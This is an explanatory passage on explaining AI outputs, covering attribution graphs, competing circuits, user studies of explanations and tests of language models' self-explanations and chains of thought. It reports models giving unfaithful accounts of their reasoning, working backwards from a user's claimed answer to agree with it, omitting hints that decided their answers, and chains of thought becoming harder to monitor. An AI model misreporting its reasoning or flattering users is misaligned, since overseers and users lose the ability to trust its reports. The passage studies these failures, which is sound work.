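The graph for 36 + 59 contains several parallel paths. One estimates the answer, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. In another, which computes the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. A number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

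Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers also made a graph for the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on the model. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91 instead of the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6. So the graph predicts that the last digit will change, but not always what the new digit will be.

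These two answers don't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 also carry a 1. Better evidence comes from suppressing the rough-size features, which weakened the features for the final sum but didn't affect the last-digit path. The schoolbook method has no rough-size path, because it never estimates the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from training, in which the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training texts but learns to do them by a different process. Its explanation is plausible and describes a correct way to add, but it isn't faithful, because the model didn't add that way. One sum can't show how common such mismatches are, so measuring that requires behavioural tests on many outputs.

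### Tests on new inputs and completeness

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so a good test is whether its parts have the same function in other prompts. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year, 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Nothing in the citation looks like a sum, so this is strong evidence that they understood what the feature does.

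Other predictions were less accurate. The team found features that represent a rhyme the model has planned before it writes the line. When they activated such features in 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended with the intended word in 70% of cases. They also found features for unfamiliar names. These features seemed to make the model decline questions about unknown people, but activating them did not make it decline a question about Michael Jordan.

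Many of these interventions had to be much stronger than normal activations. This raises the same worry as deleting words from a text, since the network may respond oddly to a state it would never reach by itself.

Another test is completeness, or how much of the computation the graph accounts for. Ameisen and colleagues measure what share of the influence on the output they can trace through features back to the prompt, rather than to error nodes. In one graph for the smaller model, that share was 61%. Shortening a graph to make it readable leaves out more. For one made-up acronym, cutting the graph from 236 items to 27 lowered a more lenient completeness score from 0.87 to 0.58.

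Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight", by their own judgment, for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. So even the company that built the model could not currently meet a rule requiring this kind of explanation for every output.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

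Different explanations of the same output can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check for a 1 followed by a 0, or a 0 followed by a 1. Both methods always give the same answers, through different intermediate steps.

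The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues kept one circuit at a time, deleted everything else, and checked whether the circuit still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly, and on average each allowed more than 500 interpretations of what its units were doing.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches in total, with at least one for each algorithm.

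The 85 circuits are not very surprising, since a network can contain spare routes to the same answer, and a circuit that works alone may do little in the intact network. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because the researchers intervened on the whole network and two different algorithms still passed.

The problem grew with network size. The median number of circuit-based explanations was 38 with two units in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number. Méloux and colleagues accept that these toy networks differ drastically from language models, but say someone would have to show why the problem should disappear in larger ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

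Attribution graphs also depend on researchers' choices, such as which type of replacement model to use. Ameisen and colleagues gave their smaller model an analogy to complete, in which Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to a missing word. With one type of replacement model, the graph had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which merged into features in the first layer when they used the type they prefer. Researchers can also explain a network without circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes work from the 1990s that represented a network as a machine moving between a limited number of states.

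Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on what it is for. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. If two circuits agree on every possible loan application, the applicant can use either to find out whether a longer credit history would have changed the decision. But an auditor who wants to know whether the network infers an applicant's ethnicity while reaching its decision needs to know which circuit it uses.

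Simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in these experiments. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose judging explanations by several "explanatory virtues", meaning qualities that give us a reason to prefer one explanation to another. They call an explanation valid if it is about the model itself, refers to things that really exist in it, traces causes through a mechanism, and could be proved wrong. The virtues help to choose among valid explanations, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that they also tend to lead towards the truth.

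The addition case shows why explanatory virtues such as simplicity can't replace interventions. The explanation that the model carries digits is simpler than the one with parallel paths, covers every sum, and fits what people already know about arithmetic. People would probably prefer it on those grounds, but it is false of this model. Virtues are more useful for choosing among explanations that have passed the same intervention tests. Even then, someone has to show that training tends to produce tidy mechanisms, and the addition circuit is some evidence that it doesn't.

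### What a model can put into words

A model can say it carried a digit when it did not, which raises the question of which internal steps it can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied this in later Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in the model's vocabulary, their method, the Jacobian lens, finds the activation pattern that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to write that word, either immediately or later on.

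The lens can pick up words that the model never writes. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

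Other steps don't depend on these patterns. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The model's report of the passage's language and its choice of which language to write in therefore had partly different causes, and a user who relied on the report would be wrong about the choice.

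This could explain the addition case, if the features for rough size and last digit are among those the model can't report. But the lens also found steps in arithmetic. While Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's readings in that order. In other tests, swapping number words often didn't change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues say the model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the lens, which only covers single vocabulary items, may represent them badly.

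The lens also can't show that a model will report a step truthfully. In safety tests, the lens detected words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model's output mentioned no such ideas.

The "global workspace" in the title is a neuroscientific theory of how some brain activity becomes available for people to report and reason with. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the patterns they found play a similar role in the model and share some of the structure the theory describes, such as limited capacity. They take no position on whether models have experiences. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) commented on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* after several exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues were still revising their paper, partly in response to the neuroscientists' questions, so the commentary isn't a fully independent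 check. *J-Space*, an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model, which others can also examine.

### Whether the output was justified

A complete and correct graph for 36 + 59 would explain why the model wrote 95, but someone who doubted that 95 was the right answer would learn more from the carrying explanation. That explanation does not describe how the model got its answer, but anyone can use it to check the sum.

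Knowing the mechanism behind an output can still help someone decide whether to trust it, especially by revealing that it had poor grounds. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a well-known one that he didn't write. Features that lead the model to respond that it can't answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Karpathy's name apparently activated the familiar-name features, which weakened the tendency to decline even though the model lacked the information to answer correctly.

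In another case, a user gave the model a calculation that included the cosine of 23423 and said he had got 4 by hand. The model wrote out steps that led to 4. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from his answer, choosing 0.8 for the cosine because the next step was to multiply it by 5. Someone who read only the written steps could have mistaken them for an independent check of the user's result.

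A sensible mechanism supports an answer less strongly than a faulty one counts against it. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and raised liver enzymes, and asked the model which other symptom to check. It suggested disturbed vision. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active inside the model, and suppressing them changed the suggestion to decreased appetite, a sign of a gallbladder problem. A doctor might reason the same way, which is somewhat reassuring. But the graph contains no evidence that disturbed vision is a sign of preeclampsia, so a doctor has to know that from medicine.

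A model can also make a good suggestion through a mechanism that is unclear. For a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the model suggested asking about chest pain. Lindsey and colleagues call this an excellent question because the answer would help distinguish heart failure from an acute coronary problem. They couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two conditions. A doctor could defend the question on medical grounds without knowing how the model arrived at it.

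A doctor who did want to check the mechanism would find it hard. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of items and tens of thousands of connections, and the software for exploring it takes time to learn. In practice the doctor would read the researchers' simplified diagram and have to trust their labels. Ameisen and colleagues report that they mislabelled many features even when studying addition, where they could check every possible sum.

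## Whether the recipient understands the explanation

An attribution graph that a doctor can't understand may be what an engineer needs to repair the model. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) follows the philosopher Paul Humphreys in treating opacity as relative to a person. A system is opaque to someone who doesn't know the parts of it that matter for explaining its behaviour, and different people need to know different parts.

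*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four definitions of an explanation from software engineering and combines them into one. It defines an explanation as information that helps a representative of a target group understand something in a given context and for a given goal. The paper also proposes adding correctness, because a definition based only on understanding would leave out faithfulness. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) similarly requires a simplified model to fit the original and be easy for its intended users to understand.

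A representative applicant has the knowledge typical of the group, but a real applicant may have much less. A lender could test its explanation letters on typical applicants and still confuse an applicant who knows less.

### What different people need to know

Zednik uses a loan system to show how these needs differ, with six roles taken from Richard Tomsett and colleagues.

| Person | What they need to know |
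|---|---|
| Bank teller who enters the data | The format for a date of birth |
| Employee who decides on the loan | That an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk |
| Applicant | Which factors contributed to the refusal |
| Past applicant whose data trained the model | Which personal data the training set contains |
| Auditor or lawyer | Whether the model links a foreign birthplace to high risk |
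| Software engineer | Which internal variables to change to correct the model |

Zednik thinks applicants should learn which facts about them affected the decision, but not how the system turns inputs into outputs, partly because the company owns those calculations. But our applicant also needs to know whether improving just one of those factors would get her the loan.

People may also want an explanation because they care about a property of the system, such as fairness. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review for the construction industry, Langer and colleagues distinguish between whether a system has such a property and whether a person can tell. An engineer might use an explanation to find and remove a bias, while an auditor might use the same explanation only to establish that the bias exists.

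Kasirzadeh (2021) objects in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* that Zednik's framework covers only what people need to know and leaves out social and ethical values. In her example, a hiring algorithm rejects Nora, a competent candidate. The company could explain the rejection by pointing to features of Nora's CV, or by comparing her with Aron, who had a very similar CV but had stayed longer in his jobs. It could also cite its design choices, such as which features represent a candidate, whose careers went into the training data, and what the algorithm optimises.

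Choosing among these explanations involves value judgements. No purely statistical rule determines whether Aron is the right person to compare Nora with, and Kasirzadeh shares Mittelstadt's worry that a company could choose an explanation to hide the main factors. Sometimes the problem is a design choice that no list of features would reveal. Kasirzadeh cites a healthcare system that used the predicted cost of patients' care to measure how much they would benefit from it, which harmed Black patients. A patient told only which of her features affected the result would not learn that the system had equated benefit with cost.

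In another version of the example, the algorithm rejected Nora because she is a woman. Kasirzadeh goes too far when she says that this is not a good explanation, even if it is true and Nora understands it, because gender should play no part in the decision. Nora has reason to object to the decision, and this is the explanation that would help her do so. Values can rightly affect which true explanation someone gives her, but a cause can explain a decision even when it is shameful.

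### Predicting what the model will do

One way to test whether people understand an explanation is to ask them to predict the model's outputs on other inputs. Researchers call this simulatability, and they measure an explanation's contribution as

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose our applicant has to predict the lender's decision for the three other kinds of applicant in the loan table. She would get half of them right on average by guessing. If she learns that either a good income or a long history would have got her the loan, she can predict that the lender approves all three, which raises her accuracy by 50 percentage points to 100%.

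If she learns only that her credit history was too short, she may conclude that the lender refuses everyone with a short history. She would then be right about two of the three but wrong about her colleague, who has a short history and a good income. Her accuracy would be 67%, a gain of 17 points. Both explanations are true, but one would help her understand much better how the lender decides.

The subtraction matters because someone who knows which borrowers tend to repay can predict a good model's decisions fairly well without any explanation. The explanation also must not give away the answer, as "refused because of low income" would if people read it about the same applicant whose result they have to predict.

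Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran tests like this with people in 2020, using LIME, Anchors and other methods on text and on tables of data. They found clear benefits in very few cases, one of which was LIME on tables. (Researchers also use simulatability to test the explanations that language models write about themselves.)

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, give an invented example of what people gain from a predictable system. A clinic sends patients with chest pain to a cardiologist the same day if they score 2 points or more. It gives 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for raised troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle) and 0.5 for being over 65, and it subtracts 1 for a clear cause outside the heart. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points, and if her troponin result comes back high, she has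 2.5. Any nurse can work out in advance how each new result will affect the decision.

The clinic then adds a chatbot. A doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin result changed, and it replies that this "depends on the overall picture". Its reasons sound sensible, but she can't use them to predict its next recommendation. Pafla and colleagues conclude that a system is explainable only if people can probe it and anticipate what it will do. The chatbot could also give a definite but false answer, so the doctor would still have to check its answers against its later behaviour.

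People who can predict a model's output may still miss its mistakes. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people models that gave the same predictions but differed in how many features they used and whether people could see their workings. People were better at predicting a model's output when it used few features and they could see its workings. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at spotting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information.

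### Testing with and without people

In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in cost and realism:

- Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on the people who will use them, doing their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that ordinary people can do, such as predicting a model's output.
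- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people, and relies on a formal measure such as the size of a decision tree.

The deletion scores in ERASER are functionally grounded, so they can't show whether anyone understands an explanation.

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration suggest combining these kinds of test for medical devices. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) would first check that an explanation stays stable when the image changes slightly, then that it agrees with what experts would mark, and then that it is faithful. If an explanation passed all three checks, clinicians would do their task with and without it to test whether it helps them work better or faster. Lago and colleagues designed this process with clinicians in mind, and screening the explanations first saves clinicians' time.

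The order would work badly for developers. Lago and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies sick patients by reading the patient information printed in the background of a scan. An explanation that highlighted the printed text would be faithful, and it is the one a developer would most need, but it would fail at the second step because it would disagree with the experts.

### When explanations raise trust but not accuracy

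*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to give a system the benefit of the doubt, from reliance, a willingness to depend on it. Researchers can measure reliance by counting how often people use the system's answers. A good explanation should make people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

When a study uses a very accurate model, an explanation that only persuades people can appear to improve their understanding. Suppose people accept 60% of a model's answers, whether right or wrong, and a persuasive explanation raises that to 75% for both kinds. If the model is right 80% of the time, people's accuracy in judging its answers rises from 56% to 65%, although they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, their accuracy stays at 50%.

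Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether or not it was right, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). The paper reports that Sunnie Kim and colleagues found the same for explanations from language models in 2025, although people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or inconsistencies. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites evidence that people are more sensitive to whether a model's responses are consistent than to whether they are correct. If so, people are likely to accept a consistent explanation of a wrong answer.

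Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a model's answer from the effect of its explanation in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In their study, 27 people each worked on up to 16 visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, then again after seeing the model's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation, which was either text written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap for another network's answer.

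| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With an explanation as well | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The model's answer made people more accurate, but the explanation only made them more confident. In a second experiment with 100 people, no kind of explanation improved accuracy significantly compared with seeing the model's answer alone.

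The result was very different for verbal reasoning. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that six of the answers were right. Each group of 20 got a different kind of help.

| Shown to participants | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
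| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People with the model's explanations did better than the model itself, which was right 60% of the time. They also corrected more of its errors, so the explanations did more than persuade them. Still, they left more than half of its wrong answers uncorrected, and the groups were small, with only 20 people each.

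One likely reason for the difference between the tasks is that readers can check an argument about an LSAT question against the text in front of them. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only when they help people verify the answer. An explanation can do this without being faithful. For example, the schoolbook method of carrying lets a reader check 36 + 59 even if the model didn't use it.

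Palod and colleagues studied people who couldn't easily check a model's answers. They gave 125 high school graduates eight science and mathematics problems each from a hard Indian entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 saw something different alongside the answers, and participants earned a bonus for every answer they judged correctly.

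| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their results support this only weakly. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but raised acceptance of right answers by about 14. Chains of thought did not change acceptance of wrong answers. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw no explanation.

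Showing people arguments on both sides looks most promising, since only the groups shown these arguments or summaries accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the group shown no explanation. But each group made only about 200 judgements, so differences of 6 or 7 points in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance.

The form of an explanation can also matter. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments in which Chen and colleagues gave non-experts a model's advice with either highlighted features or similar past cases. Only the similar cases improved people's overall performance, on both tabular data and text. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* itself explores replacing human participants with AI models. On the text task, the models were so accurate without help that advice could improve their answers very little, which made them poor substitutes for the people an explanation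 is meant to help.

Some people don't engage with the material enough for an explanation to help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of 77 people working with a language model that researchers had supplied with plausible false information. Those who relied on the model too much often didn't read the task carefully and copied whole paragraphs. They also accepted false claims even after hesitating.

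### Why satisfaction is weak evidence

Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the chains of thought. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the arguments after seeing R1's answers, without access to how R1 reached them. People were therefore most satisfied with the texts least connected to the process they were supposed to explain.

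People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the chain of thought helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%). They rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a chain of thought helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

People's ratings of explanations sometimes match how useful the explanations are. In the LSAT study, the model's explanations got the highest ratings for understanding and clarity and also led to the best answers. But Hase and Bansal found in 2020 that people's ratings didn't indicate how much an explanation helped them predict the model's behavior. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Manasi Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw explanations one at a time rated responses as equally trustworthy whether the explanations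 were faithful or unfaithful.

People may also prefer an explanation because it leaves out something awkward. *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) reports that healthcare professionals consistently preferred explanations that fitted their situation over technical ones. In its example, a system recommends lowering a patient's dose of blood pressure medicine. The technical version lists SHAP values of +0.12 for age, −0.08 for recent blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney tests. The friendlier version says that her blood pressure has been good and her kidneys are getting weaker.

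The friendlier version omits age, which has the second-largest value. If positive values favour a lower dose, the patient's blood pressure counted against the recommendation, yet the text presents it as a reason in favour. A doctor might well prefer this text and find it medically sound, but it would mislead her about the system.

### Scoring an explanation by the decision it improves

If satisfaction is a poor measure, one could judge explanations by what people do with them. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman summarises a proposal she made with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun that anyone who offers a new explanation method should specify a decision it is meant to improve, how people will use the explanation, and a rule for scoring the results. The decision could be which treatment a doctor chooses, or whether a refused applicant works on her credit history.

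Suppose a loan officer gets one point for every loan decision that turns out well. Approving everyone would earn 70 points per 100 applications, and a perfectly rational officer who used all the information on the forms would earn 80. Hullman and her co-authors call this 10-point difference the theoretic value of explanation. If real officers earn 74 points with the model's output and 77 when they also see an explanation, the explanation's behavioural value is 3 points, half of the 6 they could still have gained. But if the rational officer could earn only 75, we could learn little about the explanation from an experiment that found almost no benefit, because there was almost nothing to gain.

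Hullman points out that explanations like LIME's are worthless to a perfectly rational decision-maker, because they contain nothing about the outcome that isn't already in the input, which this person would already know how to use. Real people benefit from explanations because they can't work everything out for themselves. The applicant especially can't, since she sees only her own form and doesn't know how the lender treats anyone else.

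The proposal makes it harder to praise an explanation for vague benefits, but it depends on choosing the right score. A reader of Hullman's post imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, some students might enrol out of indignation. They would score worse if only regret counted, but they would be acting on values that the score left out. Hullman agrees that a full theory should allow for badly specified decisions, and says the paper discusses this.

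A better score might solve that problem, but the reader also objected that it is disrespectful to subject someone to an algorithm she can't see into, and suggested that an explanation might partly make up for this. On this view, which some laws support, the lender owes our applicant an explanation even if she has already borrowed elsewhere and has nothing left to decide. Measuring explanations by whether they improve decisions would give this one no value. But one could still check whether she understood it, for instance by asking her whether the lender would approve her colleague.

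## Tests of the explanations language models give of their own outputs

If our lender used a language model to assess applicants, it could ask the model why it recommended a refusal and get a fluent explanation within seconds. Researchers can test this explanation much as they test LIME, by changing something and running the model again. The right change depends on how the model came to write the explanation.

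Some self-explanations are post hoc, meaning that the model writes them after its answer. Such an explanation could be faithful because the same network produces both, so whatever made the model count a short credit history against the applicant could also shape its explanation of the refusal. The explanation can be unfaithful if the model merely imitates the way people explain refusals. The model that described carrying a digit to add 36 and 59 seems to have imitated explanations of addition in the same way.

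The steps a model writes in its chain of thought can help produce its answer. The chain of thought is unfaithful if the answer was already determined before the model wrote the steps and they don't describe what determined it, or if they leave out an important influence on the answer.

Researchers can also train a model to describe its own internals, using measurements of the network as the correct answers. The model's reports could be faithful because training pushes them towards the measurements. They can fail where the measurements are wrong, or on questions the training didn't cover.

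### Planting a cue

One test checks whether a model mentions something that is known to have influenced it. Researchers add a cue to a question, such as "Hint: B" at the end of a multiple-choice problem:

1. Ask the question without the cue and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the cued answer.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the cue.

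If a model changes its answer to 40 questions when researchers add a cue, and mentions the cue in 12 of its explanations, it has left out a cause in up to 28 cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since many models vary their answers when asked the same question again. Researchers also need to know how often the answer changes without a cue.

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They put surface biases into prompts, which affected the models' answers. The models' explanations didn't reflect these biases, according to Kunz and Kuhlmann's *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024).

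Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models also failed to mention hints that had decided their answers. Reasoning models may still be more faithful than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than models without this training, but it used only one type of hint, which exploits a model's tendency to agree with the user.

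A failed cue test shows that the explanation omits a cause, but the causes it names may still be real. Suppose the lender's language model approves our applicant, then refuses her when someone adds a note that a colleague advises against the loan. Its explanation cites only her short credit history. By Lewis's test, her credit history doesn't explain why the model refused her the second time rather than approving her again, because it was short both times.

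But her short history may still have contributed to the refusal, since the model might have approved an applicant with a long history despite the note. The cue test can't settle this, because nobody changed the history. If the model still refused after someone changed it, that would be good evidence that the explanation gave a false cause.

People also leave causes out of the explanations they write. Kunz and Kuhlmann give the example of someone who says that eating less beef helps the climate because cattle emit methane, without mentioning deforestation. They had three people rate 200 outputs from GPT-4. At least two raters found an explanation in 137 of the outputs, and 79 of those listed contributing factors, which Kunz and Kuhlmann treat as a sign of selectivity.

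An explanation counted as misleading only if at least two raters agreed that it was, and no explanation met that threshold. But the raters checked for problems such as arguments for a wrong answer. They couldn't tell whether an explanation described how GPT-4 had reached its answer, so this result isn't evidence that the explanations were faithful.

Omissions matter especially to someone who reads chains of thought to catch a model doing something wrong. Researchers call a chain of thought monitorable to the extent that a reader can detect misbehavior from it. *Lie to Me* reports earlier work showing that models can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor because they leave out key factors. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its latest model's chain of thought had become less monitorable.

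*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In cases that failed the cue test, it replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and counts the original as faithful if the answer changes.

A changed answer shows that the text mattered. But the hint may have led the model to write one-sided arguments for B in that text, which then led it to answer B. Someone who read those arguments would know an intermediate cause of the answer but would wrongly think that the model had favoured B on the merits.

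### Cutting or changing the chain of thought

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether chains of thought influence answers at all. They used a language model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and altered its chains of thought in four ways:

- They cut the text off after each sentence and made the model answer at once. If the answer stays the same, the rest of the text made no difference.
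- They inserted a mistake, let the model continue from there, and checked whether the answer changed.
- They reworded the text, in case the model had encoded information in its choice of words.
- They replaced the text with dots, in case the model benefits only from the extra computation that a longer text allows.

In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain of thought, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the answer options, and chose 4.67%. It followed the altered step even though the question still gave 24%.

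The influence of the text varied greatly between tasks. The first two scores below are roughly the share of answers that changed when researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake, averaged over the places where they did so.

| Task | Score when cut | Score with a mistake | Accuracy without chain of thought | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
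| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model nearly always answered the easy science questions correctly without writing a chain of thought first, so writing one could do little to improve its accuracy. On logic questions, the chain of thought changed many answers but hardly improved accuracy.

Lanham and colleagues found that replacing a model's chain of thought with dots didn't raise accuracy compared with giving it no chain of thought, and that rewording the chain of thought made little difference. They therefore found no sign that this model was using the extra length for hidden calculations or hiding information in its phrasing. Larger models relied less on their chains of thought in most of the tasks.

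An explanation can be faithful even if the answer doesn't depend on its text, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge. The lender's model might decide to refuse the loan because of the short credit history and then truthfully give that as the reason. Cutting the text wouldn't change the refusal. An answer can also depend heavily on a text that is unfaithful because it leaves out a hint that influenced the model.

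Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used cutting to find where in the text the answer settles. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on difficult mathematics, logic and science problems. After each sentence, they made the model answer and recorded its confidence in the answer it preferred. If pᵢ is its confidence after sentence i, that sentence raises its confidence by

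Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

and the sentence with the largest Δᵢ is the "commitment boundary". Suppose a model's confidence is 0.20 before it writes anything and 0.25, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.96 after each of four sentences. The boundary is the third sentence, which raises its confidence by 0.65.

Such jumps were common. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump often came well before the end, after 13–23% of the text for gemma-4-26B and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the problems. Before the jump, models sometimes became confident in a different answer and then abandoned it. After the jump, the text often included phrases of doubt and attempts to recheck the result, but the final answer stayed the same.

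Scalena and colleagues call this later text epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. The cutting test alone doesn't show this, because the answer would also stay the same if the later text were a real check that found no mistake.

To test the later text more directly, they changed some of its numbers by up to 5 and ran gpt-oss-20b again on competition mathematics. For comparison, they changed numbers in the text before the boundary and removed everything after it.

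| Share of numbers changed | Answer kept, earlier text altered | Answer kept, later text altered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more than the later text, but the model was still using the later text to some extent, since the answer changed in 28% of cases when half the numbers in it were wrong. The comparison also favours the researchers' conclusion, because the model still had the whole original derivation when they altered the later text, but had no intact copy when they altered the earlier text.

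Scalena and colleagues kept only chains of thought that helped, excluding cases where the model could answer correctly without one and cases where the chain of thought raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Their results therefore don't show how often models write chains of thought that make no difference from the start. Lanham and colleagues found that these are common on easy questions.

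### Asking for an edit that changes the answer

A model can also give a counterfactual explanation of its own output. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, asked Llama 3-8B to classify a review that said a film only hinted at being a blast. The model classified it as negative. They then asked the model to edit the review as little as possible so that the classification would reverse. It replaced "Alas, these are only hints" with "And indeed, these are more than just hints".

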